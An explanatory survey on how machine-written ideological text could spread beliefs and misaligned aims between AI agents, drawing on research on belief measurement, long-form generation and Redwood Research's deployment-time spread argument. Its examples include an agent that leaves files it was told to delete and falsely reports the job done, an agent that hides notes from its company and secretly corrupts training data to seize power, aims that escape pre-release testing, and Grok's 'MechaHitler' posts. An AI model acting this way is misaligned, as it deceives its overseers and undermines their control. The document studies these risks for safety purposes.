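# Machine-written ideological text and the spread of beliefs between AI systems

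## What it means for one AI system to take a belief from another

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding tools and research assistants run on such models, and a growing share of the text they read was written by other models. A model can also write a long case for a doctrine for very little money. Beliefs might therefore pass from one AI system to another with no person in between, including beliefs that lead a system to act against the wishes of the people who run it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because they use the word "belief" for several different things.

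Suppose a software firm runs two copies of a model on the same project. The first is told to write documentation. Partway through, it saves a forty-page essay to the shared folder, arguing that an AI system's saved notes are part of that system, so deleting them seriously wrongs it. The second copy is told to clear out old files. It reads the essay, leaves every file of notes in place and reports that the job is finished. Several descriptions fit these events, including that the first copy converted the second, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

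A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software around it draws one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Any token with a probability above zero can be drawn, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) points out, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A model's context is the text it can use when producing its next words. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model.

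Both copies in the example are agents, which means the model runs in a loop with tools such as file access, web search or messaging. Many agents also keep a memory file that they write in one session and read in a later one. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built workspaces much like the firm's, with six agents, shared files, private messages and a file named MEMORY.md. At the end of each episode, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last turn to write in that file.

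Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. Later rounds of training shape the model into an assistant. Deployment begins when the developer puts the finished model into use. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, however much text the model processes.

### Three routes from one model's text to another

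A belief can pass most directly from one AI system to another through the context. Once the second agent opened the forty-page essay, every token it produced depended partly on that text. The effect is limited to one running copy for one session, because the context is lost when the session ends and the next session starts from the same weights without the essay. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* acknowledges that current models are stateless in the sense that they process only their present input. Redwood is an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

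Saved files and web pages last longer. If the agent writes "never delete notes" into its memory file, it reads that line at the start of tomorrow's session. A comment in shared code or a web page that a search tool later finds works the same way. The weights still have not changed; the text is stored outside the model and enters a context again later. An earlier post, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, describes how an AI that is well-behaved at the start of a deployment might become consistently misaligned through updates to its long-term memories. Because the text is stored in a specific place, someone who finds the file can delete it, and the agent's next session starts without that text.

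Training data is the slow route, and the only one of the three that changes the model itself. If the essay reaches the web and a developer collects it for a later model, training on it alters the weights. Every copy of that model then carries whatever effect the essay had, and an inspector would find no sign of the essay in the context. One essay among trillions of tokens may well have no measurable effect, so the number of documents that make the same claim matters a great deal. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a concentrated version called synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model is trained further on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. The paper compares this with putting the claim in the system prompt, the simplest form of the context route.

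A belief can spread through several of these routes in sequence. For example, an agent reads an essay, records its thesis in a file and publishes a version of the file, and a crawler then collects that version for the next model's training. If any of these steps fails, the thesis does not reach the next model this way.

### What a model's belief is, and how researchers measure it

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can believe anything. On a demanding view, a belief must be an internal state of the model that meets certain standards. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four, usually given as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and allows that models may have no such state. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, start from the more permissive view that a system believes something if its words and actions follow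 a stable pattern, whatever machinery produces them. On either view, models might have degrees of confidence while the experiments meant to measure them pick up something else, a concern Keeling and Street (2024) raise in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

Researchers can study persuasion between models without settling whether models have inner convictions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as what it states when asked or what its choice of action implies, both of which an outsider can observe. Let x be a question, y the answer and c the text that the model has read in the meantime. The belief has shifted if p(y | x, c), the probability of the answer after reading, differs from p(y | x), the probability before. For an action a, the comparison is between p(a | x, c) and p(a |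 x). This definition is very broad. An instruction to play a character who loves whales would also change the probabilities, though few people would call that persuasion.

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to record the answer it gives when asked. Geng and colleagues ask the model to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, or to rate its agreement from 0 (fully with the opposing statement) to 100 (fully with the supporting one).

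A finer measurement reads the probabilities behind the answer. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a question with seven options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities that the model gives the options, its belief is

b = (0·p₁ + 1·p₂ + 2·p₃ + 3·p₄ + 4·p₅ + 5·p₆ + 6·p₇) / 6,

a number between 0 and 1. Such a score can register a small movement that leaves the final answer unchanged. It also hides some differences. A model split evenly between the neutral option and the strongest agreement scores 0.75, and so does a model split evenly between options five and six. Where a developer does not reveal the probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

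The remaining way to measure a model's belief is to observe what the model does. Someone who wants to know a model's stance on veganism can ask it, or have it book a restaurant and see which one it picks. Economists have long distinguished people's stated preferences from their revealed ones, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models.

These measurements often disagree, sometimes for mechanical reasons. An assistant may open its reply with "As an AI model", so a researcher can learn little about the answer that follows from the probabilities of the first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings badly misrepresented the written answers of assistant models. Numbers also cause trouble because a model writes them piece by piece, as *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) explains. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and gives probability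 0.30 to the rating 40, 0.25 to 71, 0.25 to 75 and 0.20 to 10. The most likely rating is 40, but the most likely first digit is 7, with probability 0.50, so a model that always picks the most likely next token writes 71 or 75.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the possibility that training may teach a model to report distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. Freedman and Toni found that the reason a model gave for a choice only partly matched the factor that best explained its choices. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did. An agent's long explanation of how the essay changed its mind is therefore rather weak evidence that the essay did so.

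A single answer is even weaker evidence of a belief. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports, from a survey of earlier work, that measured political positions change with the wording of the question, the format and order of the options, the model's persona and the user's identity. The choice of test can matter as much as the model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that leading models sided mostly with left-wing parties on a Swiss policy questionnaire but mostly with centrist ones on real Swiss referenda. Showing that an essay changed a model's position therefore requires asking the same question in the same form many times before and after the model reads it, and preferably in a second form as well.

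Yamin and colleagues propose two conditions for treating a probability that a model reports as the belief behind its decisions. First, the report must reflect all the relevant information that the decisions draw on. If the decisions track the truth better than the report would allow, the model has information that it did not report. Second, as the reported probability rises, the decisions must lean further towards actions that turn out well if the claim is true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, go further by treating the belief as a hidden number that every reply reflects with some noise. They estimate it from sixteen different questions about the same case. Both teams report that the fit is good for the most capable models and considerably worse for weak ones, so a shift in one answer from an old or small model is especially hard to interpret.

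Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the model, to one running instance of it, or to a persona that the instance has taken on. In the firm's case the weights never changed, so whatever the essay altered belonged to the running instance. A fresh instance of the same model would have cleared the folder.

### Repeating, agreeing, acting and passing on

The second agent could respond to the essay in four ways that people tend to run together.

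An AI system could repeat another system's text without agreeing with it, for instance in a summary for a manager. Some agent systems store every incoming message word for word and feed it back later. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in these systems the architecture copies the text, and no agent has adopted anything.

The system could agree with the text and tell anyone who asks that deleting notes is wrong, but this agreement may also be shallow. Models show sycophancy, which *MillStone* (2025) describes as a tendency to agree with the stance expressed in the prompt, so a model with forty pages of advocacy in its context may simply be agreeing with them. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs that a model is doing more than parroting a claim: it uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents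 true statements.

A system could act on the text, as the agent in the example did when it left the notes alone. But that agent might have mistaken the essay for company policy, or concluded that files someone had defended at such length were not safe to delete. Either mistake would lead it to keep the files without coming to believe that notes have moral worth. As a practical consequence, according to the LessWrong post *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, one misaligned model can steer others through the files it leaves behind, even if the others do not become misaligned independently.

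An agent could also pass the idea on, by messaging a third agent or writing the thesis into a memory file for its successors. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "mind virus" only for an idea that leads the agent adopting it to transmit it further. A hop is each transmission from an agent that holds the idea to one that does not, and the adoption rate is the share of exposed agents that take up the idea, as measured by a stated test. The same researchers distinguish ideological viruses, which implant a belief or goal, from action viruses, which only compel a concrete behaviour and so can spread over many hops without any agent agreeing with anything.

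Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model grade each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3. They counted an agent as infected only if it scored 3, meaning the file clearly showed it advocating the ideology. They preferred this to questioning the agents afterwards, which gave noisy results. The threshold is strict, but the test would miss an agent that let the ideology guide its work without writing about it.

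None of the four responses guarantees another. An agent may forward an essay to warn its colleagues about it, or agree with all of it and still delete the notes because it was ordered to.

### False beliefs, ideologies and misaligned aims

What the agent takes from the text matters as much as how it responds. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard that any belief has to meet, so a false belief is defective. If the essay had falsely claimed that the firm keeps a second copy of every file, the agent could check the claim and drop it. It could also act on it and destroy valuable data in good faith, so false beliefs are dangerous even in an agent with good aims.

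An ideological belief is about what has value or who should hold power. One example is the belief that saved notes deserve protection, which searching the folder can't prove or disprove. Ideological beliefs can be harmless. The ideologies that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread included whale welfare as well as AI dominance over people.

A misaligned aim is a purpose that the developer and the user did not intend and would reject. The agent would have one if it began hiding copies of the notes where the firm could not reach them. The essay might lead it to do this, since an agent that believes notes deserve protection could naturally conclude that it should protect them from the firm. But an agent can also hold that belief without adopting the aim, and raise the matter openly with its managers. An agent can also pursue a misaligned aim even if all its factual beliefs are true.

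### Three views and four questions

One view is that the spread of misaligned aims between deployed models is a serious near-term risk. A second is that this spread is weak and driven mostly by people. A third is that models agree because they are alike, and would say much the same things even if they had never read each other's writing. Which view is right depends on four factual questions: whether reading an argument changes what a model says and does, whether an idea survives being passed from agent to agent, whether published machine-written text changes later models, and whether agents that share a story act on it together.

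## How language models write book-length and ideological text

All four questions depend on a model being able to produce a long document. As recently as 2024, most models stopped after a few pages. The methods that removed this limit are fairly simple, and they work for political tracts as well as novels.

### Why models used to stop early

A model can always generate another token, so in principle a reply could go on forever, but developers cap its length. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, can read up to 200,000 tokens but write at most 64,000, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The output limit is about 48,000 words. A model can also end a reply itself by generating a token that marks the end, and in 2024 models ended their replies long before they reached any cap.

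Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, with requests such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. The researchers suspected that the limit came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example requests paired with good replies. They made three versions of a set of 180,000 examples, removing every reply longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. Models trained on these versions wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 2,000-word filter removed only 0.1% of the examples. All of these models had been trained on far longer texts before fine-tuning, so the limit came from the short replies in the fine-tuning examples, and more training could change it.

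A longer text is also more likely to go wrong by chance. If one draw in 100,000 lands on a token that sends the text off course for good, a reply of 1,000 tokens stays on course 99% of the time, but a text of 133,000 tokens does so only about 26% of the time. The sampler, which is the rule for drawing the next token, therefore matters more in a book than in a short answer. Raising one of its settings, the temperature, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compares samplers across 29 models. At high temperature, performance dropped little or not at all with samplers that kept to a small, stable set of candidates, but collapsed with those that let in very unlikely tokens.

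### Outline, sections and revision

Bai and colleagues got around the limit without changing the model. They first prompted it for a plan that gave each paragraph a main point and a word count between 200 and 1,000. They then prompted it for the paragraphs one by one, each time supplying the original request, the plan and everything written so far. This method increased GPT-4o's output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. On requests for 4,000 words or more, its score for matching the requested length rose from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100, and its quality score rose slightly, from 85.3 to 87.5. They then used the method to write 6,000 long examples and trained smaller models on them, which could then write more than 10,000 words in a single reply.

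*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of such examples. The model tries many replies and is trained to produce more like the ones that score well. Separate models score each reply for length, writing quality and formatting, and none of these scores depends on whether the text is true.

Giving the model everything written so far takes more compute as a book grows, so many systems give it a summary instead. The prompts in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) show the usual sequence for a novel. The model writes an outline with word counts, then an opening segment. For each further segment, it receives the outline and a summary of the story so far. When the summary gets too long, the model condenses it in response to another prompt.

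A summary loses details that seemed minor when the model wrote it. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) replaces the summary with a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot points, such as a planted clue. The model updates this record after each chapter, and it can also search, reread and correct earlier chapters. The surrounding program counts the words in each draft and sends it back if the count is too far from the target. For a tract, a similar record might list the definitions in use and any promised answers to objections.

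In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) build the planning into the model. They summarised about 6,000 public-domain books at several levels, from single scenes to the premise of the whole book, then trained a model to turn a request into a plan and the plan into the original human text. They work for a company that sells such writing technology, and they report that their model beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. It still has trouble following the plan consistently over a whole book. They complain that ordinary assistants explain too much and settle conflicts too directly, habits that probably do less harm in a tract than in a novel.

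Dividing the work among several agents has had mixed results. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write all the paragraphs at once, which is faster, the quality score for the longest texts fell from 87.5 to 80.9 because GPT-4o wrote each paragraph without seeing the others. Wan and Chen tested a system in which several agents write a 10,000-word story together. The system scored 7.4 out of 10 for quality with one underlying model and 8.4 with another. The same two models scored 8.7 and 9.2 when they wrote the whole story in a single reply.

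### Length, consistency and repetition

Leading models can now write about 9,000 words without much help. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a range of systems 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while the older GPT-4o averaged only 1,241. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) gets longer texts by asking for the work in 20 parts. Essays from GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 36,000 characters, and those from GPT-5 about 313,000, or roughly 50,000 words.

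Models still control length poorly when they have to write everything in one go. Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words and accepted anything within 20% of that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the first attempt 21% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 74%. Models can also overshoot. In Li and colleagues' test, LongWriter-Zero averaged 13,393 words, a third more than the longest length requested.

Both teams measured consistency by having another language model look for contradictions, such as a character whose age changes, and dividing the count by the length of the text. Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. Errors tended to appear around the middle of a story and in passages where the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens. Wan and Chen extended the test to 100,000 words and compared their structured record with a running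 summary. They counted contradictions between roughly the last 10,000 words of each story and everything that came before.

| Length of story in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

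The figures are contradictions per 10,000 words. With the record, the rate was not much higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000, and writing quality scores stayed around 9 out of 10 at every length. A book written this way would still contain dozens of contradictions.

These counts depend heavily on which model does the judging. Li and colleagues counted about 0.1 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories. Wan and Chen, counting in a similar way but with a different judge and a harder subset of the same requests, found more than 5 in stories that the newer GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single reply. The newer model is unlikely to be fifty times worse, so the counts are useful mainly for comparing methods within one study. Wan and Chen also found that a judge reading a whole book reports far fewer contradictions per page than one reading a short story, because it does not list them all. A firm that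 used a model to review long documents before adding them to a shared folder would probably miss many faults for the same reason.

Researchers have measured repetition less carefully. Bai and colleagues noticed that their method sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or added needless summaries. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), which studies how much a model's output length varies between attempts at the same request, reports, based on earlier tests, that even advanced models repeat themselves severely. Such repetition spoils a novel but may not be a fault in a tract meant to spread a belief.

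### What a 100,000-word tract costs

An English text of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the model's price as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. Writing a tract of that length once therefore costs about $2.70 (133,000 × $20 / 1,000,000).

Now suppose that the model writes it in 50 parts of 2,660 tokens each and rereads all the earlier parts before each new one. It reads nothing before the first part, one part before the second, and 49 parts before the last. The total is

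2,660 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,660 × 1,225 ≈ 3.26 million tokens,

which costs about $13 at the list price and brings the bill to about $16. Most of this rereading covers text that the provider's computers have already processed, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text kept in a cache. If each part is read once at full price and from the cache after that, the rereading costs a little over $1, and the whole tract costs less than $4 before any charge for storing the cache.

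The actual cost depends on how much the model writes beyond the final text. Plans, reasoning and rejected drafts all count as output, so Wan and Chen's system produced about 950,000 tokens for a story of 108,000 words. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, a story cost $1.32 on average. The same token counts would cost about $32 at Opus 5.5 prices. Cost also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Finout (2026), whose business is tracking software costs, reports that the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 raised some customers' costs by up to 35%.

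Even the highest of these figures is far less than it would cost to pay a person to write a book. A thousand different tracts would cost between $1,300 and $43,000, which helps explain why machine-written encyclopedias and propaganda sites have already appeared. Readers are scarce, but other AI systems can read a thousand tracts for about $530 at the Opus 5.5 price.

### Proofs and tracts

Text that is easy to produce causes less trouble when readers can check it easily. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. No panel of mathematicians could read that much quickly. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro,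 its most expensive service. Citing Scientific American, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean author can leave a step unproved by writing the word "sorry" in its place. In August, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The Lean files for those results contained no such gaps, according to Quartz (2026), so a reader need not trust the 249-page manuscript that came with them. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

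The October release has been only partly checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody outside the company had verified the claims. Lean also can't be used to determine whether a result is new or worth having. Still, once someone pointed out the sign error, OpenAI had little choice but to withdraw the proofs.

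Readers can check only parts of a political tract, such as its dates, its quotations and whether its conclusions follow from its premises. The essay in the firm's shared folder rests on the premise that saved notes have moral worth, and no program can check that premise. The essay could pass every consistency test that Wan and Chen apply and still persuade a reader of something false, or of something that is neither true nor false. An AI system that reads such a tract has to rely on its own judgement, which the tract is written to change.

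### Ideological text that nobody ordered

Anyone can ask a language model to write an ideological tract, and Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the ideologies they tried to spread. Models might also produce ideological text without being asked. Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and his colleagues ran an experiment to test whether bad working conditions could cause this. He discusses the work in Stanford GSB's *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*.

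The post *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. Half of the agents had their work accepted quickly. The other half went through five or six rounds in which a manager rejected adequate work without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and whether poor performers faced being "shut down and replaced". They told some agents that a coin flip had decided their pay. At the end, each agent rated political statements from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

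Agents that had done the grinding work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was that they agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was small in absolute terms, at 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. The researchers also report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of answers within a group. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 0.6, usually considered a medium to large effect. A small shift can produce a d that large because a model gives nearly the same answers from one session to the next. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not.

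Unequal pay and rude managers made no big difference. The agents became more critical of society after pointless revisions, but not after being paid less because of a coin flip. This slightly weakens the interpretation that they were reacting to injustice.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers tested whether the attitude would last. They asked agents to write a brief note for a future instance of themselves, then gave the notes to new agents that did only the easy work. The notes nearly always described the working conditions but rarely mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote "remember the feeling of having no voice". On average, agents that received notes from the grinding condition also showed the shift in attitude. This is the memory-file route described earlier, except that the researchers had asked for the notes.

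Many readers objected that the agents were only playing a role. Models learn from a large body of writing about pointless work and arbitrary bosses, often in political terms. A context full of unexplained rejections resembles the opening of such a story, and a political survey prompts the model to continue it. Hall and his colleagues largely accept this account, but reply that an agent playing a resentful worker could still decide an insurance claim differently. The experiment did not test this, because it measured survey answers and opinion pieces. The researchers left sabotage and shirking for later work. Some agents also wrote that they seemed to be in a test. The follow-up does not rule out role-playing either, because a note about arbitrary rules gives the next agent the same kind of opening that the rejections gave the first. A better test would give agents with such notes an unrelated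 decision, with no survey and no mention of politics.

If the role-play account is correct, ideology that no one requested comes from the training data, and the working conditions only bring it out. This fits the view that models agree because they are alike, because in the main experiment, models from three companies lost faith in the system without reading one another's writing.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated two-dimensional world that gives agents much more time and freedom. They must find energy to survive, and they can talk, reproduce and leave behind texts that later agents may read. A separate model, the "AI Anthropologist", studies the records without intervening. The technology company Cognizant opened the world to the public in the summer of 2026 and published *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) on 4 August.

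In one of its stories, Cognizant's staff planted a mock scripture as a joke, with six commandments on how to rank well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but over many generations its successors grew to more than 2,550 numbered practices. A sect claimed that content invoking mercy ranked 68% higher. Then 675 agents calling themselves "Destroyers" removed 98.6% of the accumulated text, and most of what survived was advice to tell the truth and respect consent. The doctrine became long because agents kept adding to it, but no agent outlined it or kept a record of its claims, and it was far from consistent.

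In another family line, agents wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations and adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS". Agents in a third line set quotas for reproduction, and the line's most widely read texts were manifestos against reproducing.

Cognizant picked these stories from thousands of daily interactions as some of the strongest examples, and it has an interest in making its world look lively. People planted the scripture, and the rules of the world made reproduction possible, though Cognizant says that nobody designed the behaviour. The agents' names may also have affected what they did. The agent that robbed a newborn neighbour and boasted about it was called "bad_troll", and the poets' founder had a name but no personality instructions. To find out how much of the doctrine came from the agents, Cognizant would have to run the same world several times, with and without the planted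 scripture, and count every text the agents wrote. There are similar doubts about human influence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

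## The case that misaligned aims can spread between deployed models

In Hall's follow-up experiment, the researchers asked for the notes that shifted other agents' political answers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that agents could also pass on a dangerous aim without being asked. He set out the argument in May 2025 and returned to it in May 2026, when he called this the most plausible way for current models to come to work consistently against their developers. However, he thinks it is quite unlikely to happen yet.

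### From one bad session to many

Mallen doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes down to four:

1. A model that behaves well in almost every test takes up a misaligned aim in some rare situation after release.
2. The copy with that aim writes something that other copies later read, such as a memory file, a message or a comment in shared code.
3. Some of the copies that read it take up the aim too.
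4. An aim that concerns the distant future gives any copy that holds it a reason to recruit others, while an aim that ends with the current task does not.

If all four hold, an aim that began in a single session can become common among the running copies without anyone retraining the model, a process called deployment-time spread.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen, suggests several ways the first copy might go wrong. It could happen by chance, or because the task is very ambitious, since current models seem to misbehave more when they can't succeed without cheating. A copy that has hidden one mistake may then have to conceal the cover-up too. Or a model that learned in training to pursue high scores might notice that nobody is scoring it any more and start to reason about what to pursue instead. Mallen thinks the outcome of that reasoning is very hard to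 predict.

The fourth premise explains why an ambitious aim might outlast a modest one. A copy that wants to change how a company treats AI systems over the next ten years gains a great deal if later copies share that aim, because they can work toward it too, while a copy that only wants to finish today's report gains nothing from later copies wanting the same. Copies don't have to plan any of this, however. Redwood Research also describes a version in which a copy finds a bad pattern in earlier work and continues it.

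Whether the aim spreads depends on how many copies read the text and how many of those adopt the aim. Suppose one copy holds the aim at first, and each copy that holds it leaves a note that 20 later copies read. If one reader in ten adopts the aim, each holder produces two more, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If one reader in 25 adopts it, each holder produces 0.8 more on average, and the aim dies out after about five holders in total. These rates are invented, but *Mind Viruses* measured real ones in small groups of agents.

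A model that wants to spread an aim may still fail. A note that helps a copy pass today's check is immediately useful to every copy that reads it, but a note about a ten-year plan doesn't help any of them with their current work. Training also selects among a model's motives much more strongly than a folder of notes does, so it would be surprising if notes produced a power-seeking model when training had not. Sloppy work or cheating would probably spread first. A defender of the argument can answer that a model has little reason to think about the long run during training, because nothing it does in an exercise outlasts the exercise. In deployment, its work stays in place and later copies continue it.

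### An agent that leaves notes about AI welfare

In Mallen's example, an AI system at a developer dislikes part of how the company handles AI welfare, but notices this only in certain contexts. Its response is usually trivial, such as replacing the filler tokens in its own processing with more pleasant ones. Occasionally, it writes a prominent note to make later copies more inclined to improve AI welfare. It expects the company to object to the cost, so it hides the note in a memory store that people can't read.

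Later copies read the note, and some write their own. After enough rounds, concern for AI welfare might become a lasting value, strong enough to motivate the system to take power over the company. For example, the system could secretly corrupt the data the company uses to train its next model.

Every step is modest except the last, from preferring pleasant filler to seeking power. Mallen explains this much larger step only by accumulation and by the advantage that long-term aims have in spreading. Notes could also get weaker as copies summarise them and drop details. Mallen grants that the system's motives here might be justifiable. That makes the example more worrying in one respect, because a well-meaning copy is more likely to accept a note arguing for a decent cause than one arguing for harming people.

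### Why tests before release could miss it

Safety researchers have paid more attention to deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a hidden aim during training and behaves well until release. Such a model has to recognise when people are testing it and avoid revealing its aim over a very large number of tests. In Mallen's scenario, the model has no aim to hide during testing because no copy has acquired it yet. He concludes in the 2026 post that deployment-time spread could become a risk at a lower level of capability than deceptive alignment.

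Testing can miss a misaligned aim simply because the aim is rare. If it arises in one session out of 100,000, a developer that runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once, but ten million sessions after release would produce about 100 cases. The tests may also lack the conditions that trigger the aim. A model might consider an ambitious plan only when it clearly has real computing power and influence within an organisation, and tests rarely offer either.

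Shared memory makes the problem harder. A developer could fill a mock memory store with as many notes as the real one will hold, but Mallen points out that those notes would not have the same history. The notes in a real store are the ones that many earlier copies of the model kept, rewrote or cited over months of work. To reproduce that history, testers would need to run something close to the whole deployment.

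This advantage applies only to getting past the tests. Once the aim starts to spread, the copies that hold it still have to avoid detection by people and monitoring programs, which gets harder as the number of copies grows.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Farlow, Rush and Ceruti made a related argument in "Machines vs Memes", a series they wrote at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They considered agents that learn by watching one another. An agent copies a sequence of moves if it can do something equivalent and expects a high reward from the result. They defined a power-seeking agent as one that chooses actions that keep as many future options open as possible. Such an agent can behave in more ways than an agent pursuing a single goal, so an observer is more likely to see something it can copy. The copied behaviour will tend to keep options open too, and the habit could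 survive the removal of the agent that started it.

This argument leaves out the reward that would lead one agent to copy another, and the ability to copy is not enough on its own. The series also reports no experiment with power-seeking agents, and its agents watch each other move rather than read each other's writing.

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), Seth Herd argues that new beliefs can change how a language model agent applies the values it already has. For example, an assistant that aims to be helpful and honest towards people might store the conclusion that some AI systems are people. Its stated values would remain the same, but it would apply them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

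Herd also explains why developers are likely to accept the risk. Few employers would want a worker who can't form new memories and has to start from written instructions every morning. He sees no clean way to separate the learning that makes an agent useful from the learning that shifts its values. His argument applies even to a single agent with a memory. Mallen treated the memories as competitors, some of which give the agents that read them a reason to write more of the same.

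### Grok and "MechaHitler"

When Mallen first published his argument, he called the risk speculative and wrote that nobody had seen a clear example. Less than two months later, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler. Mallen now cites the episode as an example of a stray character trait spreading during deployment.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to include a directive to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). By 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", a character in the video game Wolfenstein (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). That day, Grok's account posted that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts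 it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025).

Musk and xAI then gave several explanations. Musk first called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed a fault in the system prompt, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI published a longer apology late on the Friday. In that apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company traced the problem to an update in the code around the bot, which it described as independent of the language model itself. It said outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours.

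If that account is right, the behaviour came from the context and not from a change in the weights, though xAI had an interest in blaming the surrounding code rather than its model. The posts that xAI blamed came from users, but Grok replies in public threads, so some copies may well have read what other copies had written and continued in the same way. That would be spread in Mallen's sense. The changed instructions and the users who deliberately provoked Grok could also explain Grok's posts without any such spread. xAI could separate these causes by rerunning the same requests, first with Grok's earlier replies removed and then with the old instructions restored, and counting how often the name appears.

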